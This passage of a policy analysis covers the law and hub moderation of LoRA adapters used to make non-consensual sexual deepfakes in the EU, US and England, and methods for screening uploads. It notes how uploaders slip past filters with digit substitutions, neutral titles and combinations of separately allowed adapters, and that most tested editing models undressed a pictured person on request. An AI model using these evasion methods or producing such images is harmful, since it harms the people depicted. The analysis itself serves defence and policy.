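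The EU's Digital Services Act relies on other laws to determine what is illegal, rather than listing forbidden images. It defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or through its connection with an activity. A file of weights is information, so the Act covers an adapter whenever another law makes that adapter unlawful. A hub therefore has to know those other laws to apply the Act.

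The Digital Services Act requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically, to decide on each report promptly, and to tell the person who made it what they decided. If a host removes something, it must give the uploader its reasons. A host is not liable for illegal material that users store as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. A report can establish that knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see the illegality without a detailed legal analysis. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store.

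An adapter openly described as a tool for undressing people in photos could meet that standard of obviousness. A report that an actress never agreed to an adapter of her face is harder to judge, because the hub may need to work out which country's law protects her likeness and whether an exception for satire applies.

Larger platforms have further duties, such as handling appeals and suspending users who repeatedly post plainly illegal material. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from these duties. The strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than the 12 to 13 million visitors Civitai had worldwide in late 2024.

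### Rules about the people who make and share images

The Take It Down Act also made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. For a generated image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime. The Act does not criminalize making an image of an adult and keeping it, so it leaves out much of what people do with a downloaded adapter.

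English law covers the creation of faked intimate images as well as their sharing. It has covered sharing since January 2024. The offences of creating such an image and of asking someone else to create one came into force on 6 February 2026, according to the law firm Richard Nelson LLP. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the timing to the outcry over sexualised edits of people's photographs produced by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

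The request offence applies to public and private requests, whether or not anyone fulfils them. A Civitai bounty for a sexual picture of a real woman would therefore be a crime if someone posted it from England without her consent. A bounty for an adapter of the same woman is harder to prosecute, because the poster is asking for a tool, not an image. Most of the bounties Ghosh and colleagues collected were for adapters.

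Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the government would make creation and requesting "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must take active steps against priority offences as well as respond to reports. For a hub with bounties, that would mean checking requests before they go live.

Under a 2024 directive on violence against women, EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce and publish sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Many national laws already cover some of this conduct, but how much they cover varies.

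### Rules about running systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to cover the tools themselves. The European Commission had not proposed this, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the idea to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The resulting ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and Cooley, a law firm, notes that it does not exempt systems already on the market.

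The amendment prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular use. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to providers, meaning those who develop a system and put it on the market, if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. It also applies to them if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For deployers, who use a system under their own authority, the ban applies only if they use it to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately,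 so cases such as a man at home making a nude image from a colleague's photograph are left to criminal law.

All of this applies only if there is an "AI system". According to the AI Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter is even further from being a system, because it does nothing without a base model.

An adapter that reproduces an actress's face probably falls outside the ban when it is offered on a download page, because it isn't a system and its maker can plausibly say it is for portraits. Someone who builds it into a web application has made a system, and whether the ban applies then depends on how easily visitors can get sexual images of the actress. If they can also load a nudity adapter with one click, it would be hard to argue that getting those images takes significant technical modification.

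The purpose of an undressing adapter is plain. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in instructions and advertising, so the adapter's title, description and sample images would all be evidence. Any site or app that runs the adapter to undress real people in photographs without their consent is illegal. It is doubtful whether the file alone is also illegal, which is an odd result for a law against "nudification". An adapter bundled with a ready-made workflow would be closer to an AI system.

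A general image editor that alters any photograph on request is a system, and undressing people is an obvious misuse of it. Its provider must therefore have adequate safeguards, even if it never advertises that use. The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent images of people undressed this way or make them sufficiently unlikely. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices. However, regulators should consider how a provider distributes the system when deciding what corrections to expect after misuse.

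When a hub only stores files that other people uploaded, it is probably not the provider of anything, and the Digital Services Act sets its duties. When it runs the same files in its own generator, it is offering a system under its own name and needs safeguards. The same adapter could therefore be tolerable as a download but unlawful in the hub's generator. Hugging Face's Spaces are harder to classify, because a user builds the application while Hugging Face supplies the computers.

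Consent has to be for the particular generation. A performer's earlier pornographic work isn't consent to new images of her, and neither is an uploader ticking a box to say she agreed. Under the preamble, a system meant for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The ban doesn't cover invented people or cartoonish pictures, so most adult material made with adapters remains lawful under it.

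The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version would help hubs most by settling when an adapter, alone or with its base model and instructions, counts as a system. Until then, a cautious hub would treat undressing adapters as covered. It would lose little of value, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For small companies the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a hub with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000.

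### Rules about the file

#### Computing thresholds and data protection in the EU

The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and these duties concern the model itself. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original's training computation is unknown, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

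An ordinary adapter is nowhere near this. Take the 15-minute likeness adapter that Hawkins and colleagues described, and suppose the graphics card performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is generous for real training. The adapter then takes

900 seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 1/120,000 of the threshold. The same card would have to run at full speed for three and a half years to reach it. Even a maker who reached it would mostly have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, none of which concerns the consent of the person depicted. The ban on intimate material applies regardless of how much computing was used.

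Data protection law is more promising for someone who wants a likeness adapter removed. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered that a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it necessarily contains personal data. The same reasoning should apply to a face. If so, whoever publishes the adapter needs a legal basis, and the person depicted can object or ask for erasure even if no one has made a sexual image with it. The opinion concerned AI models in general, and a hub could still dispute how it applies to adapters.

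#### The British ban on undressing tools

Britain's ban on undressing tools, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. It makes it a crime to create, modify, provide or offer any "thing" intended for generating purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so it doesn't matter whether an adapter counts as a system. The offence also covers things that only help someone to create such images. A separate offence covers tools for making child sexual abuse images.

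Holder of the law firm KANGS explains that a purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. The test for the tool is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied it to create such images. An undressing adapter would normally meet this test. A likeness adapter with modest sample images and a neutral description probably would not, but tags such as "sexy" or a note that the training pictures were explicit would help a prosecutor.

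The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, describes the offence as a strict liability offence, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended any abuse. The defendant has to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of intimate images without consent. Ministers justified this by arguing that makers and suppliers know best what precautions they took. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company officers who consented to the offence can also be guilty.

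Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence covers tools "irrespective of whether they are used to generate consensual or non-consensual intimate images". A maker who intends a tool only for consenting adults would therefore have to rely on the defence and show that the precautions were good enough. Civitai formerly relied on a notice telling users to keep pictures of real people work-safe, which would be weak evidence of having taken *all* reasonable steps.

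Hubs have a partial exemption. A hub that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was such a generator when the user supplied it, and promptly removed the file or disabled access on finding out. Once the hub knows what the file is, it can't wait for proof that somebody used it on a real victim before acting.

This exemption covers storage, so it may not protect a hub that runs the adapter in its own generator, since the hub is then supplying a service. When a user orders an adapter from Civitai's Training Studio, Civitai's computers produce it, so a prosecutor could also argue that Civitai made the adapter.

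The offence applies in England and Wales and to British nationals and companies that act abroad. It is less clear whether an American hub supplies a file in England when someone there downloads it, and English prosecutors would find it hard in practice to act against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

#### American state laws and Section 230

No federal law in the United States deals with adapters made to depict adults in this way, but some state laws apply to tools. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes people liable for distributing software or other technology whose primary purpose is to produce an individual's likeness or voice without authorisation. Legislators were thinking mainly of imitated singers, but the wording also fits a likeness adapter fairly well and doesn't require a sexual image.

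California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows lawsuits against those who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly aid, the creation or publication of sexual deepfakes. It also targets companies that are still supplying services to a deepfake pornography site 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. A general hub is unlikely to count as such a site, though someone could sue it as a facilitator.

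Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may defeat many of these lawsuits. The 1996 federal law prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Adapters uploaded by users seem to qualify as such material. The protection is weaker when the site also runs the generator, because a site has no immunity for content it helped to create, and its own computers made the picture. Courts have not settled how far that argument goes.

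Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state laws on the use of a person's likeness. The court covering California has limited the exception to federal law, while the court covering Pennsylvania has allowed a claim under a state likeness law to proceed. A woman's lawsuit against a site over an adapter of her likeness could therefore proceed in Pennsylvania but be dismissed in California before the court considers what the adapter does.

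### Whether hosts should be liable

The practical case for making hubs liable is that they are much easier to find than uploaders or users. Civitai's "Celebrity" models came from thousands of accounts, many of them presumably pseudonymous and scattered across countries. A hub has one address and a payment processor, and it can remove a file for everybody at once. If the law applies only to images, the person depicted has to pursue each one separately while the adapter that produces them stays online. A hub that earns money from popular adapters also has an incentive to leave them up unless the legal risk outweighs the income.

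Opponents of liability point out that hubs would respond by removing too much. Hubs might face prosecution for wrongly keeping an adapter but would only annoy a hobbyist by wrongly removing one, so lawful nude art and adapters made with consent would be among the first things removed. Many components are also dual-use. An adapter that improves anatomy helps an illustrator but could also help someone fake an intimate image. Small hubs without lawyers might close or block whole countries, and some of their users would move to places where nobody answers complaints.

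The British offence has no specific defence for academic research, though its further defences cover crime prevention and investigation, the security services and Ofcom. Merely holding an undressing adapter is not an offence, but a scientist who trains one to test a detector, or sends a collection of them to a colleague, would have to argue that the work serves crime prevention or that no reasonable person would see the files as meant for making intimate images. Both arguments seem good, but a cautious university might not let its staff rely on them, and an explicit defence for research would have few drawbacks.

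In *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the EU ban but wanted to protect open-source developers who take reasonable precautions. They proposed that someone who removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application should be liable instead of the original developer. They argued that developers should answer for inadequate protection but not for every misuse, because nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard.

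This division makes sense for safety filters that someone deliberately removes. It works less well for adapters, because the maker of a likeness adapter doesn't have to remove any safeguard, and the harm may begin only when a user combines it with an adapter for nudity at home. Under AlgorithmWatch's principle, that user is clearly responsible, but the authorities are least likely to find them.

The case for holding a hub liable is strongest when a file has a recognisable harmful purpose and the hub knows about it. British law draws roughly this line for storage. Adapters made to undress people in images fit this description well. For adapters that reproduce a real person's likeness, that person's consent would be a better test than sexual purpose, because the hub often cannot see the purpose. A stricter rule is justified when the hub runs the generation itself, because it can see the prompt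 and the picture and can refuse to produce it.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has mostly concerned finished images and dedicated undressing sites. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In its template letter for undressing services, the FTC raised the lack of a process for requesting removal but said it had not formally found a violation. In September the agency was still inviting complaints about platforms that failed to respond to removal requests (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No lawsuit under the removal duty appears to have followed yet.

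Some of the more tangible results came from older laws. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in 2024 under California's law on unfair business practices. Several of the sites went offline, and one company agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop. In Britain, Ofcom fined the operator of an undressing site £50,000 in November 2025 for lacking proper age checks. The fine did not concern the consent of the people depicted. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act. The block reduced the company's legal exposure but removed no adapters for users elsewhere.

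The British offence on tools is five months old. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October 2026, so forces are at an early stage of using the offence. The EU ban has applied for only a few days. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. National enforcement matters because a hub such as Civitai, which runs other developers' models, would probably answer to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the EU's central AI Office as responsible mainly for very large platforms and for companies that build systems on their own models.

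No court or regulator in the three jurisdictions is known to have penalised a general hub for hosting an adapter of an adult. The duties below are therefore an interpretation of the laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Actor | European Union | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who makes or shares a sexual deepfake | National criminal law; the AI Act ban if acting professionally | Must not publish or threaten to publish; state law may cover making | Must not create, request or share |
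| Maker of a likeness adapter | Needs a legal basis under data protection law to publish it; must not build it into a banned system | May need the person's permission under state law | Must not supply it for use in making intimate images |
| Maker of an undressing adapter | Must not build it into a system for use without consent; position of the bare file uncertain | May be liable under state law | Must not make or supply it without taking all reasonable steps against abuse |
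| Hub that stores files | Must handle reports and remove illegal files once it knows of them | Must remove reported images within 48 hours; no matching federal duty for adapters | Must promptly remove a generator once it knows what the file is |
| Hub that generates images or trains adapters | Must have adequate safeguards in its generator | May be liable under state law; Section 230 protection uncertain | Must take all reasonable steps if its service counts as a generator |
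| Base-model developer | Must document a general-purpose model; must have safeguards in any system it offers | No specific federal duty on adult deepfakes | Little exposure unless it supplies the model for making intimate images |

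## Deciding which adapters to forbid

Few laws specify how a hub should treat an adapter that makes ordinary portraits of an actress, so the hub has to write its own rule for most files. The rule can depend on the purpose the uploader declares, the images on the file's page, the person the file depicts, or what the file can produce.

Five imaginary files show how these rules differ:

- an adapter of a film star's face, with modest sample images and a neutral description
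- an adapter of a private person's face, which a former colleague made and presents in the same way
- a professional model's adapter of her own face, which she uploads herself
- an undressing adapter that works on a photograph of anyone, with a description that admits this and sample images of invented women
- an anatomy adapter that corrects badly drawn bodies, with nude sample images of invented people

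### Declared purpose

Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, consider judging models by intended use, known misuse or capability, which they liken to legal tests of intent, knowledge and strict liability. They think intended use is the easiest test for a hub to apply, because a moderator can often infer it from a model's title and description. Tracking what people do with a model elsewhere, or predicting what they might do, takes far more work.

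GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has such a rule. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy forbids projects that are designed for making NCII or that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make it. Moderators consider the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites, as well as the help its maker gives users. An adapter hub's moderators could also look at tags, sample prompts and the uploader's other files.

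The undressing adapter would fail this test and the other four files would pass, including the one of the private person. The rule blocks very little lawful work. Its weakness is that the uploader writes most of the evidence, so an undressing adapter titled "summer outfits" might well pass. During the public consultation recorded in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else".

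During the consultation, the developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, complained that GitHub was about to remove it. GitHub staff replied that they wanted the project to stay public and asked for a few changes. According to the developer, they wanted him to delete links to MrDeepFakes, the deepfake pornography site. Researchers who train deepfake detectors could keep using the program, but so could anyone who wanted to make deepfakes. A rule based on purpose mainly makes abusive tools harder to advertise, which has some value when many of the users are beginners.

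### The images on the page

Civitai's old ban on showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" applied only to the pictures on the site. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai gave examples of unacceptable clothing, poses and body parts. It also said it didn't "condone" depicting people in ways they had not agreed to, but it didn't require uploaders to show that the person had agreed.

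A rule based on an adapter's outputs is easy to apply, since a classifier can screen sample images and a moderator can check the doubtful ones. It was also the usual approach when Gorwa and Veale surveyed eleven model-sharing sites in November 2023. Nine had a content policy, and only those of Hugging Face and GitHub explicitly covered more than outputs and use.

All five files would pass on a site that allows nude images of invented people, though the model's adapter of herself would pass only if she kept her samples modest, because Civitai's ban had no working exception for consent. She has the best claim of anyone to show herself nude, yet the rule would restrict her file but not the former colleague's file.

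Moderators also have to recognise that a person in a sexual sample image is real. In *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board, a user complained that the site quickly caught famous faces but could miss people less known outside the English-speaking world. Moderators might then dismiss a correct report because they didn't recognise the person either. This is one user's account, but the problem is hard to avoid when the check depends on how famous the person is.

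Testing for nudity also fails to catch some abuse. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to people who used AI to remove women's hijabs in pictures. A classifier that looks for bare skin would probably miss such an image.

### Any real person

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai replaced its rule about pictures with a ban on "any depiction of a real person, regardless of context or rating", in models as well as images (*Policy Update*, 2025). The ban covers private individuals, celebrities and influencers. It also covers fan art that shows a character as played by a particular actor, and Civitai's example is Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones.

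A moderator who applies this rule only has to decide whether the adapter reproduces a real person, not guess how anyone will use it. The moderator must remove an adapter of a film star even if its sample images are tasteful, and an adapter of a private person if someone recognises her. 404 Media pointed out that automated systems could not detect models of people who are not well known, so the hub depends on reports to find them.

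The rule doesn't cover the undressing adapter, which has no subject until a user supplies a photograph. It does forbid the human model's adapter of their own likeness and an authorised adapter of an actor. Civitai's announcement made no exception for historical figures, so the rule would presumably also forbid a history teacher's adapter of Abraham Lincoln.

Tensor.Art, a rival hub, chose a narrower wording. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, it "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts that were pornographic or depicted "real-world celebrities". A hub can enforce a celebrity rule with a list of names, but the rule would still allow adapters that depict private people.

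*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, offers some evidence of how many people a celebrity list would leave out. The researchers set up image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing pictures. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the 1,081 requests, though the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real. These requests were for edits of single photographs, whereas public likeness adapters mostly depict famous women, so a celebrity list would cover a larger share of the adapters than of the requests.

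#### Hugging Face's consent rule

A hub can also forbid likenesses unless the person agrees. Hugging Face came to emphasise consent gradually. Its first terms, in 2021, required little more than that content be lawful and not misleading. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2022 policy that had rules for comments but left models to public discussion. In June 2023 the company put comments and models under one list of restrictions. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explained that the company would emphasise consent because the law on people's images and privacy was still developing.

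The 2023 list restricted "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover any likeness adapter. The wording captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes clauses that require explicit consent for sexual content and separately forbid violations of privacy. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces another clause that lets Hugging Face moderate other material with consent as "a core value".

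Under these clauses, the model's own adapter is acceptable. The film star's adapter is a matter of judgment, because a portrait adapter isn't obviously sexual content and her face is already public. A hub that wants to forbid such files should write "an adapter that reproduces a real person's appearance" into its rule rather than leave moderators to infer it from "privacy".

Adapters that clearly break a consent rule can also stay online if nobody enforces it. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models with explicit file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed only some of them after the journalists sent it the links.

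### Capability

The strictest rule would forbid any adapter that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), whatever its maker intended. To apply it, a moderator would load the adapter into a suitable base model and try to produce a sexual image of a test subject. This test would catch an undressing adapter whatever its title.

It would also catch many other models and adapters. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the top nine did so. People also use these editors to remove backgrounds and restore old photographs. All five test files would fail too, since a face adapter can produce nudes on a base model that draws them, and better anatomy makes a fake more convincing.

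A milder form of the rule requires uploaders to take precautions. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face users must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload content that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Limiting the duty to the most serious harms makes it easier to justify, though a moderator still has to decide which steps are enough.

### The results compared

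| Rule | Film star's face | Private person's face | Model's own face | Undressing adapter | Anatomy adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if honestly described | Allowed |
| Images on the page | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with modest samples | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any real person | Forbidden | Forbidden, but hard to recognise | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
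| Any real person without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden, but hard to recognise | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Capability | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The best result comes from forbidding both likenesses without consent and files made or promoted for undressing people, since no single row gives a good answer for all five files. Together these rules remove the undressing adapter and the adapters of the film star and the private person, and they keep the model's own adapter and the anatomy adapter. The hub must still recognise private people and check consent, both of which are hard.

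### When two permitted files combine

Under all of these rules, a hub judges one file at a time, so it can miss the harm that adapters do in combination. A hub might allow an adapter for the film star's face because its samples are modest, and an adapter for a sexual pose because its samples show invented people. Both decisions are correct under a rule about purpose or about images, but a user who downloads both files can make NCII of the film star.

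A character adapter can preserve its subject's likeness when combined with other adapters. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) measured this with face-recognition software. For some of the methods tested, the identity score fell very little when other adapters were active, and a poor likeness came mainly from a weak character adapter.

Civitai acknowledged in its child-safety commitments that some models can combine concepts they learned separately. A hub can't solve this problem by reviewing pairs of files. Pairing the 33,804 likeness adapters counted on Civitai in January 2025 with just 1,000 sexual ones would have produced almost 34 million combinations. Many would not have worked, because the two files were for different base models, but the rest would still have been far too many to review.

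Sometimes the uploader reveals the intended combination. Most of the celebrity adapters that Transformer discussed had file names or descriptions showing they were meant for particular pornographic image generators. Some were in the same folder as models for sexual positions. A purpose rule can cover such files if moderators review the uploader's whole account and treat a recommended companion model as evidence, but it can't cover a face adapter whose page doesn't recommend one.

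The hub therefore has to decide whether to remove sexual adapters or face adapters. Removing sexual adapters would take away much lawful work with invented characters, and a user could still combine a face adapter with a base model that draws nudes unaided. Removing face adapters made without the person's consent would remove less lawful work and stop the hub supplying the part that identifies the victim. It won't stop someone who gets a face adapter from another site. A hub can also refuse particular combinations in its own generator, but not once a user has downloaded the adapters.

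### Checking consent

An exception for consent works only as well as the site's check that consent was given, and the weakest check is to take the user's word for it. Luma AI's *Content Policy* allows people to upload images only of themselves or of others who have given explicit, informed consent. LetzAI's *Terms and Conditions* make users of its custom models responsible for securing the subject's image rights. These terms give a site grounds for suspending someone later, but a person who is willing to make NCII of a colleague will also be willing to lie about consent.

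A stricter rule is to require a signed release. 3DExport, a marketplace for 3D files, forbids AI likenesses of real people unless the uploader has clear written authorisation that covers commercial distribution and can prove it on request. Its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* bans sexual deepfakes without exception. But if the site asks for proof only after a complaint, the file may already have spread. A signature is also easy to forge when the hub has no way to contact the person who supposedly signed. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs require evidence of consent before they host a model, which would at least avoid the delay in checking.

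Identity verification links the release to the person whose face is shown. The adult-content site iWantEmpire requires AI-generated performers to resemble only the account owner or a verified performer. Its *AI-Generated and Animated Content* requires the seller to create a profile for the AI performer, attach the software's terms and a screenshot of the finished character, and wait for approval. If the character resembles a verified performer other than the owner, the seller must also name that performer on the content.

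An adapter hub could copy much of this. Staff could generate a few portraits with the professional model's adapter and compare them with a live photograph of her. She would have to trust the hub with her identity documents, which is risky for someone who does sex work under another name. The site sells finished pictures and videos, whereas a shared adapter lets strangers make pictures of her that she will never see. Her release should therefore state whether she agrees to downloads, to sexual images and to use with other adapters. The EU's ban requires consent to a particular use, which even a broad release may not provide.

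A registry could record such conditions. In the simplest version, people who don't want adapters of themselves add their names or faces to a list, and the hub checks new uploads against it. This puts the work on potential victims. They may never have heard of the hub, and they would have to give it a photograph of themselves to keep others from misusing their photographs.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) reverses the default, so that requests are refused unless the person has registered permission. One program works out what a user wants to generate, and another checks this against the person's conditions. People can set time limits, withdraw permission and see reports of the queries about them. The design suits hosted generation, where a program can check every request. With downloadable adapters, a hub could consult the registry only when someone uploads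 or downloads the file, and withdrawing permission would not recall existing copies.

No hub is known to have run any of these checks on adapters at scale. When Civitai announced its ban, it said it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might let likeness models return. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), which proposes controls for licensed likenesses, describes an earlier framework called DIRF that covers consent, traceability and royalties. DIRF's evaluation used only a small set of prompts. iWantEmpire's rules show that a business can ask for such paperwork, but they don't include figures on how many applications the company receives or how many false ones it catches.

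Until better evidence exists, a hub could begin by allowing adapters of real people only when those people upload them themselves. Checking that an account belongs to the person the adapter imitates is simpler than judging a release from a third party, and few lawful users would lose much by the restriction.

### Objections from creators

Adult-content creators object that hubs treat sex itself as the offence. Qiwei and colleagues lend them some support, arguing that harm depends on consent, not on whether an image is synthetic, and warning that crude tools could suppress legitimate work such as artistic nudes of oneself. In *unsatisfactory service provide by seaart*, a user of the hub SeaArt accepted instant bans for non-consensual deepfakes but complained that the filters also caught cosplay, fashion photography and classical nude studies. This is one dissatisfied user's account of image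 filters, but a broad capability rule for adapters would have similar effects. Tensor.Art's restriction on pornographic models also went further than was needed to protect real people. The objection is a good one against such rules and against Civitai's refusal to host a consenting performer's own face, but a weak one against a rule that requires consent.

Requiring consent lets politicians block satire of themselves by refusing it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the company removed models that made the Chinese president sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the company's rule against impersonation without consent. Applying that rule to one president and not the other looks like political favouritism, whatever the reason.

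A ban on adapters of all real people would make satire harder to produce, even though satirists could still publish finished songs and pictures elsewhere. If the hub made an exception for politicians, someone could use the same file to show a president in a clown costume or in a pornographic scene. The hub could instead keep the file off its download page and offer the adapter only in its own generator, with sexual output blocked. This would cost more to run, and the hub would have to treat politicians of every country alike.

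Some people suggest labelling images as AI-generated instead of restricting adapters. A label may stop viewers from believing that a politician really said something, but Qiwei and colleagues point out that it doesn't help a woman shown in a fake sexual image, and that forums which share such images already label them as fake.

Fan artists have lost harmless work under Civitai's rule, since a picture of Indiana Jones in a museum, for example, doesn't humiliate anyone. But an adapter trained on film stills of Harrison Ford reproduces his face whether it is labeled with his name or the character's, and if character names were exempt, uploaders would use them to get around the rule. A hub could still allow adapters for the character's hat, jacket and whip, or for a cartoon version that doesn't look like Ford. Fans who want Ford's face would need his permission, and most have no realistic way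 to ask for it.

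## Checking adapters when they are uploaded

A rule against likeness adapters does little unless the hub can find them among its uploads. Civitai received roughly 320,000 new models in 2024, almost 900 a day, which is too many for staff to open one by one. A hub can instead run a series of automatic checks on every upload, starting with those that need the least computing, and send doubtful files to a person. The early checks read text and pictures that the uploader chose. Later ones usually need more computing because they examine the adapter itself, which is harder to disguise.

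### Names, tags and descriptions

The first check compares the title, tags, description and trigger word with lists of names and forbidden terms. It costs almost nothing to run, but uploaders who know about it will replace letters with digits or similar characters from another alphabet, so the program has to reverse these substitutions before it searches. Wagner and Cetinic did this to identify the people depicted by Civitai's likeness adapters. They converted the substituted characters back to ordinary letters and removed extra text and symbols, so that a title like "J4ne_D0e_v2 LoRA" would become "Jane Doe".

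A language model can then judge cases that no list covers, such as a role that implies a particular actor. No one has published accuracy figures for this check on adapter uploads. The nearest evidence comes from bounties, where GPT-4.1 picked out requests for real people and Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 93% of them. That figure doesn't account for any requests GPT-4.1 missed.

Loose matching causes false alarms. According to Releasebot, Civitai fixed a fault in October 2026 that had blocked a user's competition because its name was something like "Fukushima". The first letters had presumably matched a swear word. Personal names are even harder to filter, because many invented characters share a name with an actress. Name matching also misses adapters of real women uploaded under invented names.

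Some adapter files also contain the captions of their training pictures. In October 2026, Civitai stopped checking captions for adapters trained on its site, and it now checks only the trigger word. Automatic captioning tools use so many sexual tags that searching for them would flag many harmless adapters, but a hub could still search captions for people's names.

### Example images and faces

An image classifier can rate the sample pictures for nudity, and face-matching software can look for known people in them. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates. It reports a match when a template from the upload is close enough to one on file.

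The number of people on file affects the error rate. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If a hub checks a picture of an invented woman against the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^8,243 ≈ 8%

A longer list protects more people but also blocks more innocent uploads. The hub can offset this by requiring a closer match, but it will then miss more real matches. There is little published evidence of how accurate recognisers are on generated pictures. The celebrity recogniser that Cui and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 88 of 100 test images.

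Face matching can find only the people on the list, so the hub would need a private person's photograph to cover her. It would then hold a file of people who fear sexual abuse, and someone whose face template leaks can't change her face as she would a password. EU data protection law gives special protection to templates used to identify people, so a hub would normally need explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. This applies to actresses too, few of whom will have agreed to let a hub keep their templates. A hub could reduce the risk by enrolling only people who ask, deleting their photographs once it has the templates, and using the templates for nothing else.

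The uploader also chooses the samples and can leave the face out. The hub has better evidence when someone trains the adapter on the hub's computers, because it has the training pictures. Civitai's Training Studio already shows a maturity rating for each picture. Matching faces in these pictures would test what went into the adapter, though people who train at home would avoid the check.

### Test generation

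For adapters trained elsewhere, the hub can make its own sample pictures. It loads the adapter into the right base model on an isolated machine and runs a fixed set of prompts, such as "a portrait photograph of a person", with and without the trigger word. It then repeats the prompts with the same random noise but the adapter switched off, so any difference between the pictures comes from the adapter. If the adapter produces the same face from many noise patterns, it probably reproduces one person, and face matching may identify that person. The machine scores the pictures and deletes them.

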